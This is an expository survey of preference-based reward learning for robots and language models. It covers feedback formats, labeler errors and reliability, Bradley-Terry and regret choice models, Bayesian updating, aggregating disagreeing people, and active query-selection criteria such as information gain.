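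Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, instead let people answer in their own words. The robot shows a single trajectory, and the person types a remark such as "move farther from the stove". The system learns from it as follows:

1. Beforehand, the system studies pairs of trajectories with sentences that describe how they differ. It learns to represent both trajectories and sentences as points in the same mathematical space, so that "move faster" corresponds to a step from slower trajectories towards faster ones.
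2. When a person makes a remark, the system takes the matching step from the trajectory on the screen. This gives it an imaginary, improved trajectory, which it assumes the person would prefer to the original.
3. It also assumes that the person prefers this improvement to others they could have requested. Someone who mentions the stove presumably cares more about the stove than about speed.

One remark therefore supplies several comparisons. The researchers' kitchen experiment used three features: speed, distance from a pan, and success in picking up a spoon. A remark that picks one feature and a direction has six possible values, so it can carry up to 2.6 bits, and the person has to watch only one clip.

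Ten people taught a real robot arm this task with 20 remarks and, separately, with 20 pairwise comparisons. Half started with remarks and half with comparisons, and the system chose all the clips at random. After every five queries, participants rated the behaviour the system then estimated to be best. Over the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher with remarks than with comparisons, and average scores in a survey afterwards were 23.9% higher. Remarks also took 11.3% less time per query, including typing, because people spent so long watching two clips and deciding close calls. Nine of the ten people called remarks time-efficient and one said this of comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient and six found remarks convenient.

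The same ten people had just used another version of the language system, which may have made them better at phrasing remarks or more favourable to the system. The system had already learned from hundreds of trajectories and sentences about exactly the features that mattered. It was not designed for vaguer remarks such as "be careful around that stove", which Hirota and colleagues leave to future work.

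Letting people answer in their own words may help most when each answer takes a lot of physical effort. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a kitchen robot and conveyed their preferences in three ways. Spoken or typed comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average, and a questionnaire about the robot's settings took 4 minutes 10 seconds. Pairwise comparisons would have required 153 answers, and participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. Participants reported a lower workload for comments than for comparisons on every measure.

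The contrast is somewhat unfair to pairwise comparisons, because a system that chose its queries would not ask about every pair. The researchers measured effort but did not test whether the three methods captured the same preferences equally well. Still, the questionnaire was notably fast, and when a robot has only a few settings that people understand, such as speed and distance, asking about them outright may be the simplest solution.

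### What to show

A whole trajectory lets the respondent see where each action leads, but it usually mixes good and bad parts. A short segment is easier to judge as good or bad, though it can be hard to follow. Christiano and colleagues found that on simulated robots, the system learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips. Cutting clips below one or two seconds barely reduced the time people needed to compare them, because they still had to work out what was happening. One to two seconds was therefore an efficient length for those tasks.

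In Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, the respondent watches a whole trajectory, marks the points where it turns from good to bad or back, and labels each stretch. A few marks can label many actions, all of which the respondent has seen in context. Cui and Niekum contrast this with asking for the right action in an isolated state, which people are not used to judging. In simulations, their method compared well with earlier ones. They tested it only there, so it is uncertain how precisely people would place the marks.

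Long clips may also lead people to judge mainly by the ending. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) builds this tendency into some of its simulated respondents as an assumption, without measuring it in people. At the strongest setting, a moment ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a tenth as much as the last moment.

Clips are easiest to compare when they start from the same state. If one begins with the robot upright and the other with it on its back, a respondent may choose the one with the better start. Christiano and colleagues could not reset their systems to a chosen state, so their clips generally began in different states, which they acknowledged makes comparisons harder to interpret. This problem is easier to avoid with language models, because two replies can answer the same prompt. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also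 used the same model for both replies, so they differed in whether the model had received notes about the person.

The range of behaviour shown also matters. People can't object to a bad route they never see, but having a real robot demonstrate every bad route would be unsafe. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) showed people simulated routes because a safety filter on a real arm would have removed the unacceptable ones. They cite evidence that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour overrate behaviour that people reject.

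### How answers go wrong

Asking the same person a question twice shows how often they contradict themselves. Comparing answers from different people is more common but harder to interpret, since they may want different things. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time. If every question had one right answer and people erred independently, each person would have been right about 84% of the time. But without repeated queries, we can't separate such errors from differences in taste.

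*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) shows how to look for contradictions in existing data. It compares the scores that the same person gave to similar items and counts a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Such gaps appeared in two widely used datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, though some may be justified because similar items are not identical.

When two options are nearly identical, people tend to call them a tie, answer slowly or reverse their choice when asked again. One remedy is to screen pairs before anyone sees them. For each participant, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to select, from 100 candidate pairs, the 15 with the most substantial differences that came from the personal notes. Participants still called 18% of the usable pairs about the same. Other systems choose queries by a criterion that favours easy questions.

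Fatigue can carry over from one task to the next. One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues, who went straight from pairwise comparisons to spoken feedback, reported so much effort and frustration with the spoken feedback that it distorted the group's averages. Varying the order of tasks spreads this effect but does not remove it. Researchers also discard careless work. Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people and kept data from 360 after checks that included a minimum time per round of three seconds for summaries and one second for photos.

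Repeating a query doesn't reveal an error that people make every time. People could have consistently mislabeled the OpenAI robot that only appeared to grasp its object. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A second camera angle serves the same purpose, and Shankar and colleagues showed their robot both from above and from the user's position.

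Text has its own misleading cues, notably length and confidence. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' model to human-written ones, but adjusting for length reduced that preference by about five percentage points, so length explained part of the advantage but not most of it. Some of the extra length was probably useful, so removing its effect entirely may also remove something people wanted. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied the tone of text and found that people perceived fewer factual errors when the tone was assertive. A single overall preference can't separate tone from accuracy, which is an argument for asking about factual errors separately and giving that question to someone who can check.

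### Directing attention to neglected features

People can also overlook things they can see. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug upright and away from the laptop, but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The demonstrations then give the robot little or misleading information about that distance. Earlier work by Merker and colleagues showed how a robot can detect such neglected features from the demonstrations, and their 2026 method uses the result to ask better questions.

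The robot first sorts the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the desk. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no effect on reward, and discards its conclusions about the neglected ones. Its remaining uncertainty is now mostly about the neglected features, so the informative queries it finds are pairs of routes that differ in those features. It also tells the person what it is unsure about and asks them to focus on that.

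The robot then has to interpret the answer as a judgment of those features alone. In the model, the probability of choosing route A over route B is

P(A over B) = σ( Σ βₗ wₗ [φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)] ), summed over all features l,

where σ is the logistic function, φₗ(A) is the total of feature l along route A, and wₗ is how much the person cares about it. The number βₗ represents attention. The robot sets it to zero for every feature outside the explanation, so those features have no influence on what it learns from the answer.

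In simulations without explanations, the revised starting point improved the reward of the routes the robot chose by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active selection. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one setup. Twelve people then tried the method with and without the revised starting point and explanations, in all four combinations, answering ten queries for each of two neglected features. The revised starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the result, and each helped more when the other was present. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer and reduced the workload people reported.

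The study tested the questions more than the system's ability to identify neglected features. The researchers told participants what the robot should achieve and gave the system the correct list of neglected features. In practice, a robot that wrongly classifies a feature as neglected discards something it had already learned.

In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations improved the results at first but made them worse as the number of queries grew. If people judge only the distance to a person, the robot never learns how to weigh that against the distance to the laptop. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and participants overall showed no significant preference for explanations. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not tested when to do so.

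### Choosing whom to ask

Nobody else's expertise can replace a person's own answer to a question about their taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when a person clearly preferred one reply, a language model that had read the same personal notes as the chatbot correctly predicted their choice 59.6% of the time. Automatic judges also chose the personalised reply much more often than the people it was written for did.

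Among respondents who share a goal, some will judge progress towards it better than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes models that give each respondent a reliability β, which multiplies the difference in reward before the logistic function turns it into a probability. If the rewards of two options differ by 1 and the system considers each equally likely to be the better one, a respondent with a β of 2 picks the better option 88% of the time, and the answer carries 0.47 bits of information. With a β of 0.5, those figures fall to 62% and 0.04 bits. The more reliable respondent's answer therefore carries about eleven times as much information, which can justify paying an expert much more per label.

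However, the most reliable respondent is not always the most informative. Someone who never errs picks the better option whether it is slightly or vastly better, so their choices show the order of two options but not the gap between them. People's reliability also varies by subject. Liu and colleagues describe a method that chooses the question and the respondent together, so that a medical question, for example, can go to someone good at medical questions.

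All of this requires an estimate of each person's reliability. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) has every participant judge the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios a second time and gives more weight to people whose answers are stable. Because each person is compared only with themselves, people with unusual but steady preferences keep their influence, which they would lose under a test of agreement with the majority. How to combine the answers of people who truly disagree is a separate problem. Stable answers can also be careless. A respondent who always chose the option on the left would get a perfect score if the options stayed in the same places, but swapping the options when the query is repeated would expose the habit.

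## Turning answers into a learned reward

Preference labels record which alternative won each comparison, but they don't score the alternatives. To infer rewards from these answers, a system needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each answer given the alternatives' rewards. The system can then look for the reward function that makes the observed answers most likely, or keep a posterior distribution over reward functions.

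### From rewards to probabilities

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the probit model in 1927. Brochu and colleagues used it for images, assuming that people perceive each value with a random error of size σ. For two behaviours A and B, it gives

P(A over B) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, has a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

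P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

In the right-hand version, each alternative has a strength of e^R, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength. A reward lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%.

The Bradley-Terry and probit models differ mainly on pairs where one option is much better. If they agree at a reward difference of 2, then at a difference of 5 the worse option has a 0.67% chance of being chosen under Bradley-Terry but only 0.16% under probit. One careless answer to an easy question therefore distorts a probit estimate more. Bradley-Terry remains the usual choice for neural networks, and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that uses it.

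For a choice among several options, Bıyık and colleagues use the natural extension, which divides each option's strength by the sum of all the strengths:

P(k) = e^R(k) / Σ e^R(j), over all the options j.

In this formula, the odds between two options never depend on which other options are shown, which can be unrealistic. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a fast route or a smooth one. If the designer adds a near-copy of the fast route, the formula gives each of the three a probability of one third. A real person would probably still pick the smooth route about half the time.

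All these formulas force a choice. To allow the answer "about equal", Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − (R(A) − R(B)))), and likewise for B;

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B).

With δ = 1, the value in their experiments, the formula gives two equally good clips a 46% chance of a tie, which falls to 22% when one clip leads by 2. Setting δ to 0 eliminates ties and reduces the formula to Bradley-Terry.

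### Fitting a reward to the labels

If a respondent's errors are independent of each other, the probability of a whole set of labels is the product of their separate probabilities. The best-fitting reward function is the one that makes this product largest. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute, so programs take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that lower is better. For the Bradley-Terry model the result is

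loss(R) = −Σ log logistic(R(winner) − R(loser)), over all the labels.

The cross-entropy loss scores each label by the negative natural log of the probability the system gave to the person's answer. A system that gives both answers a probability of one half scores 0.69 on every label. If it predicts a reward for clip A that is 2 higher than for clip B, it scores 0.13 when the person picks A and 2.13 when the person picks B. Training adjusts the reward function to lower the total score, and each label's effect is proportional to the probability the system gave the other answer. A label barely changes anything if the system had already given that answer a probability of 99%. Many programs count a tie as half a label for each clip.

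Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two alternatives. Standard software can solve it quickly. With few labels, though, the best fit can be an infinite weight. For example, if a person picks the faster of two clips both times they are asked, the loss keeps falling as the weight on speed grows. Designers prevent this by penalising large weights or capping them.

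### Updating on each answer

Two answers can't justify much certainty, and a Bayesian system keeps track of how much they do justify. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and multiplies it by the probability that this reward function gave to the answer:

P(w | answer) = P(answer | w) · P(w) / Σ P(answer | w′) · P(w′), over all candidates w′.

Suppose each clip has two features, speed and smoothness. The system assigns equal probability to the hypotheses that the person values speed, with weights (2, 0), and that the person values smoothness, with weights (0, 2). Clip 1 is fast and jerky, with features (1, 0), and clip 2 is slow and smooth, with features (0, 1).

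1. If the person values speed, clip 1 has a reward of 2 and clip 2 has a reward of 0. The Bradley-Terry model gives clip 1 a probability of 0.881.
2. If the person values smoothness, the rewards are the other way round and clip 1 has a probability of 0.119.
3. The person picks clip 1. The probability of the speed hypothesis rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.881) / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.881.
4. The system asks again and the person picks clip 1 again. The probability rises to (0.881 × 0.881) / (0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119) = 0.982.

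An answer helps only if the hypotheses predict it with different probabilities. If one clip had been both faster and smoother, with features (1, 1) against (0, 0), both hypotheses would have predicted the same choice with the same probability, and the system would have learned nothing about which was right.

The fourth step assumes that the person's errors are independent, so someone who values smoothness but picks the wrong clip once will probably pick the right one the next time. That is reasonable for a slip of the finger, but not for a person who can't see the jerkiness from the camera angle and makes the same mistake every time. In that case the second answer adds no evidence, so the probability should stay where it was after the first. The standard update raises it anyway, and enough repetitions make the system almost certain of the wrong hypothesis.

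A designer can build this possibility into the model. The last column below assumes a 10% chance that the person can't see smoothness at all and always picks the faster clip.

| Times the person picks clip 1 | Probability of speed, independent errors | Probability of speed, allowing for a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.812 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.876 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.779 |

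When the model allows for a blind spot, the probability peaks at two answers and then falls. A person who valued speed but made independent errors would probably have picked clip 2 at least once in ten tries, so never picking it begins to suggest a blind spot.

### Linear functions, Gaussian processes and neural networks

The example has only two candidates. A real system searches a continuous range of reward functions, and the form those functions can take determines how many labels the system needs.

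A weighted sum of features needs the fewest queries. In their user studies, Bıyık and colleagues learned rewards with three or four features from 15 queries per method. With so few weights, a program can represent the posterior by drawing a sample of plausible weights, and their spread shows what remains uncertain. However, the designer has to choose the right features, because a weighted sum can only reward more or less of a feature and can't express that a medium amount is best.

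A Gaussian process, which Brochu and colleagues used to model taste in images, can represent a nonlinear reward and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a linear reward in a game of mini-golf. Ten people privately assigned scores to eight targets, then taught a robot arm where to hit the ball by comparing pairs of shots. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of a shot. A linear reward in those two features always peaks at an extreme, such as the hardest shot to the far left, so it could never favour a target in the middle.

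After 15 queries, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of the answers to new questions and the linear reward predicted 62%. People rated the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 with the Gaussian process and 3.4 with the linear reward. Part of this gap comes from the choice of features. As Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge, a linear reward could have handled the game if its features had included the distance to each target, but the robot didn't know where the targets were. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, and on a task with ten features the Gaussian process was still behind after 200 queries. Gaussian processes also become slower as the number of labels and features grows.

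A neural network can learn its own features from raw data, which makes it suitable for video or text. Bıyık and colleagues estimate that it typically needs tens of thousands of queries. That is too high as a general rule, since 900 labels were enough for the backflip, but even 900 is far more than 15. An ordinary network also outputs a single number for each behaviour without an estimate of its uncertainty, so designers often train several networks and use the disagreement between their outputs as a rough estimate.

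### What comparisons cannot reveal

Every choice model above depends only on differences between rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so the constant cannot be learned from any number of labels. When the reward belongs to a whole trajectory, the constant does not matter because it does not change which trajectory is best. Bıyık and colleagues fix the constant by setting the reward of one arbitrary behaviour to zero.

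When reward adds up step by step, adding a constant to each step can reverse the goal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a task that costs 1 point per step until the learner reaches its destination. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length, so the same labels fit both versions. But the learner now gains a point per step, so its best policy is never to arrive. This problem comes from the same cancellation that protects comparisons from a trainer's shifting zero point.

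Designers can give every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did, so that the constant adds the same total to every policy's reward and doesn't change their ranking. They can also compare clips of different lengths, so that the constant no longer cancels out of the comparison.

The reward's scale is also ambiguous. Doubling every reward and halving a respondent's reliability β leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Weights of (2, 0) with β = 1 give the same predictions as weights of (1, 0) with β = 2, so we can't tell from the labels whether a person cares a lot about speed or cares less but answers more consistently. Scale doesn't affect which policy is best if the system maximises only the learned reward, but it matters once the designer adds another term, such as a penalty for energy use.

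Perfectly consistent answers don't reveal even the relative sizes of rewards. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. Someone who compares the outcomes and never errs will rank the prize above safety and safety above the loss, whether the prize is worth 9 points or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 10. Random errors would help, since people make more of them when two rewards are close. Asking people to compare the safe option with the gamble itself, before the result is known, would also help, as decision analysts did with the standard gamble.

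### Do people add up rewards?

Most systems assume that people comparing two short clips prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues think this doesn't describe how people judge. For example, a learner might lose a point for each step it takes. In one clip it takes two steps towards its destination, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people would choose each equally often, although nearly everyone would choose the first.

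They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return the learner could get from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return if it takes action a and then behaves as well as possible. Then

regret(clip) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], over all the steps in the clip;

P(A over B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A)).

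Each step towards the destination has zero regret. Each step away loses one point and adds another step, so two such steps have a total regret of 4. The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. A clip of someone winning the lottery has a high summed reward, but it also has regret because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them the rules and rewards of a delivery game, in which a van crosses a grid to reach a destination without hitting sheep. Fifty people passed a comprehension check and gave 1,812 labels. On labels held back for testing, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicts individual answers well, though part of the loss comes from ties, each of which has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model.

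With sets of 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 labels or more, both always did. If anything, the test favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help it. With the first batch alone, it produced worse driving than random moves.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why systems that assume people judge by summed reward can succeed even if people judge by regret. In that case, the system learns the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), instead of a reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other. A policy that maximises its sum takes the best action every time, so the mistake does no harm if the estimate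 is exact. If the estimate is slightly too high, the values around a loop of actions can add up to more than zero, which creates a positive reward cycle. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping reinforcement learning and taking the action with the highest estimated advantage. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats both the regret and summed-reward models as mainstream and uses the same result to justify fitting summed rewards.

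Regret has practical and psychological problems. To calculate it, a system must know the best behaviour under every reward function it considers, so it has to solve the task repeatedly or approximate the solution. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model also assumes knowledge of how actions change the world. It proposes a compromise in which people judge a clip by its rewards and by how promising its final state is.

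People may also judge a clip by what they think the learner can manage rather than by what a perfect learner could do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff, which is the best route for a flawless driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. They showed some people a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well, and others a video of the car drifting and crashing. Everyone then compared the same 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster clip and a more cautious one. The people who had seen the crash favoured caution more (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The Bayesian update can't average out this kind of systematic error, because a misleading first impression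 can bias all of a person's answers in the same direction.

In simulations, though, correcting such beliefs didn't always help. Dandekar and colleagues trained a learner that acted at random 10% of the time, using labels from simulated respondents. Labels from a respondent who assumed the learner behaved perfectly gave a better policy (average return 3.11) than labels from one who knew the true figure (1.47). When the learner acted at random half the time, the accurate belief gave the best result.

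A designer can also try to get people to answer as a preference model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed only the wording of the question in the delivery game. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already close to judging by regret. Each version of the question had only nine respondents.

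Training had a stronger effect. Ten people learned to calculate summed reward and ten learned to calculate regret, and both groups followed their assigned rule more closely than an untrained group did. But the system learned comparatively poor policies from the labels of people trained in summed reward, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the limits on what such labels can identify. In a second experiment, people trained on the delivery game judged a different game. Those trained in regret fitted the regret model no better than untrained people did, possibly because the calculation had tired them. Even so, untrained people fitted the regret model better than people trained in summed reward fitted the summed-reward model.

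The evidence favours regret over summed reward for short clips, but most of it comes from grid games and an overlapping group of researchers. A designer can avoid much of the dispute by comparing clips that start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events, because the two models then make identical predictions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that compares whole trajectories for this reason, although the system then has more trouble working out which steps mattered.

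The difference also mostly disappears when each label compares two complete replies from a language model to the same prompt, because each whole reply counts as a single action. The difference returns when people judge unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people assess a partial chain of reasoning by imagining where it will lead, and that a sum of the rewards so far leaves this out.

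### One reward for people who disagree

The discussion so far assumes that the labels come from one person, or from people who want the same thing. Developers often pool labels from many people and fit a single reward function to them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that people who label replies have a lot of discretion in interpreting the principles they are given, and often disagree. The standard loss doesn't model these differences, so it treats disagreement as error.

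Suppose 60% of respondents value speed, with weights (2, 0), and 40% value smoothness, with weights (0, 2). When they compare the fast and smooth clips from the earlier example, they pick the fast one 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 57.6% of the time. The best-fitting lead for the fast clip is log(0.576 / 0.424), or about 0.31. The system would learn the same lead if every respondent found the clips nearly equal, although none of them do. A policy that maximises the learned reward then picks the fast option every time, so the 40% who value smoothness never get the smooth option.

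A pooled reward also gives limited weight to strong feelings. Suppose the majority's lead for the fast clip stays at 2, but the minority's lead for the smooth clip is 10. The average of everyone's rewards now favours the smooth clip by 2.8, but the fast clip still gets 52.8% of the pooled choices, because a person can't pick an option more than 100% of the time. Since comparisons don't determine each person's scale, the minority's lead of 10 could equally reflect more consistent answers rather than stronger feelings.

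The result can even depend on which other options the designer includes. Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, nobody makes errors, and the system asks about every pair equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other options. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so it wins 70% overall. When pairs are balanced like this, the Bradley-Terry model gives the highest reward to the option with the most wins, which is B. If the designer drops C from the queries and everyone's preferences stay the same, A gets the highest reward.

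Weighting respondents by their agreement with the pooled reward would reduce the minority's influence further. Learning a separate reward function for each person avoids these problems. This is practical when 15 answers per person are enough, as with a few well-chosen features, but not when each person's answers would have to train a neural network from scratch. A single policy that serves everyone still needs a rule for weighing one person's wishes against another's. The designer has to choose that rule because it can't be learned from comparisons within each person's own preferences.

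## Choosing the next question

A system that keeps a posterior can calculate in advance how each possible answer to a query would change that posterior. A selection criterion turns this calculation into a score, and the system asks the candidate query with the highest score. Planning a whole series of questions would be better, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the best series. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) uses the usual compromise, greedy selection, in which the system looks only one answer ahead when choosing a query, then updates the posterior and chooses again.

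### Asking where hypotheses disagree

In query by committee, the system draws several reward functions from the posterior and asks the query on which their predictions differ most. If member m of this committee gives probability pₘ that the person will pick clip A, and the average prediction is p̄, the disagreement is

D = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)², summed over the M members.

Each candidate query requires M predictions. The method also suits neural networks, since a designer can train several and use them as the committee. A 2012 algorithm for training policies used a version of it, along with a criterion that measures how far an answer is expected to shift the posterior.

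Comparing probabilities works better than counting votes. In the merging example, half the committee might favour 24.9 miles per hour and half 25.1, which a vote count would treat as complete disagreement. But every member predicts that the passenger's choice will be close to 50/50, so D is nearly zero and the system asks a different question.

D still misranks some queries because it treats a gap in probability the same near 0% as near 50%. A query for which two equally likely hypotheses predict 40% and 60% scores slightly higher on D than one for which they predict 1% and 20%. Yet the second query yields nearly three times as much information (0.083 bits against 0.029), because an answer that is almost impossible under one hypothesis nearly rules that hypothesis out.

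### Volume removal and its flaw

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, treated choosing queries as a problem of dividing up a space. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each possible reward function is a point in a space of weights. If people never erred, every answer would rule out all the points on one side of a plane.

Because people do err, the Bayesian update only reduces the weight of each point. Volume removal chooses the query that removes the most weight even if the less helpful answer comes back:

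VR(Q) = the smaller, over the two answers, of Σ P(w) · [1 − P(answer | w)], summed over the hypotheses w.

Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how many queries their method would need. In a simulated driving task, the method approached the true reward function faster than methods that did not actively choose their queries.

The speed-or-smoothness example shows a flaw in the criterion. Its two hypotheses, speed with weights (2, 0) and smoothness with weights (0, 2), each start with probability one half. The table lists scores for three queries, including one that shows the same clip twice.

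| Query | Chance of picking the first clip if the person values speed | The same if the person values smoothness | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and jerky, or slow and smooth | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Two identical clips | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fast and smooth, or slow and jerky | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

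Only the first query can distinguish the two hypotheses, but volume removal gives the query with identical clips the same score. When the person picks one of two identical clips, both hypotheses lose half their weight. The system then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which restores their original values. Volume removal measures the loss before the rescaling, so it counts the lost weight as progress even though the final weights are unchanged.

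This problem is general. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query made of identical clips always gets the highest possible score for volume removal. The method had worked anyway because finding the best query is hard, and the search usually stops at a local optimum. These local optima were often more informative than the global optimum, so a better search algorithm could have made the system learn more slowly.

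### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which subtracts the respondent's uncertainty from the system's:

I(Q) = H(answer) − Σ P(w) · H(answer | w).

Here H is the entropy of the answer in bits, as in the earlier formula for predictable answers. The first term is large when the system can't predict the answer. The second is large when the person would find the question hard, whatever their preferences. For the first query in the table, the calculation goes as follows:

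1. Averaged over the two hypotheses, each answer has a probability of one half, so the system's uncertainty is 1 bit.
2. Under either hypothesis, the person picks their favourite with probability 0.881. The entropy of such a choice is 0.53 bits.
3. The difference, 0.47 bits, is the amount the system should expect to learn.

With identical clips, both terms equal 1 bit and cancel. They also cancel for the third query, where both equal 0.53 bits because the answer is fairly predictable and the hypotheses give it the same probability.

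Information gain costs about as much to compute as volume removal. Both require the probability of each answer under each sampled hypothesis. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the posterior is roughly a normal distribution, there is a shortcut that needs no samples. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives it as

score = log(1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀΣx),

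where p is the predicted chance of one answer, x is the difference between the features of the two clips, and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the uncertainty about the weights. The term xᵀΣx measures how uncertain the system is about the features on which the clips differ. Identical clips have x = 0 and so score zero.

### Easier questions for real people

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two criteria with simulated respondents on four tasks. Depending on the task, the respondents averaged 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run with information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. The system also learned faster with information gain. Offering "about equal" as an answer helped volume removal, because identical clips then no longer get the best score, but it still did worse than information gain.

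The researchers then recruited 15 people to teach a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 to teach a real Fetch robot. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each criterion in random order, without knowing which criterion had produced each question. After each question, they rated how easy it was and reported whether they could tell the options apart.

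People found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of those tasks, they watched the best behaviour according to each learned reward and significantly preferred the behaviour whose reward was learned from the information-gain questions.

The study is good evidence against volume removal, but it did not include random questions for comparison. In the simulations, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection, so much of the improvement in ease came from no longer favoring close calls. Information gain also relies on its choice model to predict what people will find easy. If the model assumes that everyone can see how jerky a clip is, the system may keep asking about jerkiness from a camera angle that hides it.

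### Information that doesn't change behaviour

As with the delivery robot and the stairs, an answer can be informative about the reward without improving behaviour. Suppose a robot knows that a person cares only about speed, but the weight on speed is equally likely to be 2 or 4. Comparing two clips whose speeds differ by 1 gives about 0.03 bits of information about the weight, since a person with the larger weight would make fewer mistakes. But the fastest route is best either way, so the answer cannot improve the robot's plan.

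The value of information, which Chajewska and colleagues used to choose medical questions, avoids this waste by scoring an answer only by how much it improves the best available decision. Calculating it can be slow, because the system has to find the best decision again after every possible answer to every candidate question. In 2010, Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier simplified this for questions that ask people to pick a favourite from a set. Their criterion, the expected utility of selection, is the average value of whatever the person would pick:

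EUS(S) = Σ P(w) · [reward, under w, of the person's favourite in S].

If people choose without error, the first query in the table scores 2, because each hypothesis has a clip worth 2. A query with two identical clips scores 1. The third query also scores 2 because one of its clips is ideal under both hypotheses, even though the answer teaches the system nothing. This score is reasonable if the goal is a good decision, because a robot that can be both fast and smooth should be both, and doesn't need to ask which matters more.

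Viappiani and Boutilier proved that when people choose without error, the set of options with the highest expected utility of selection is also a question with the highest value of information. A system designed to reach a good decision can therefore use the same set as both its recommendations and its next question.

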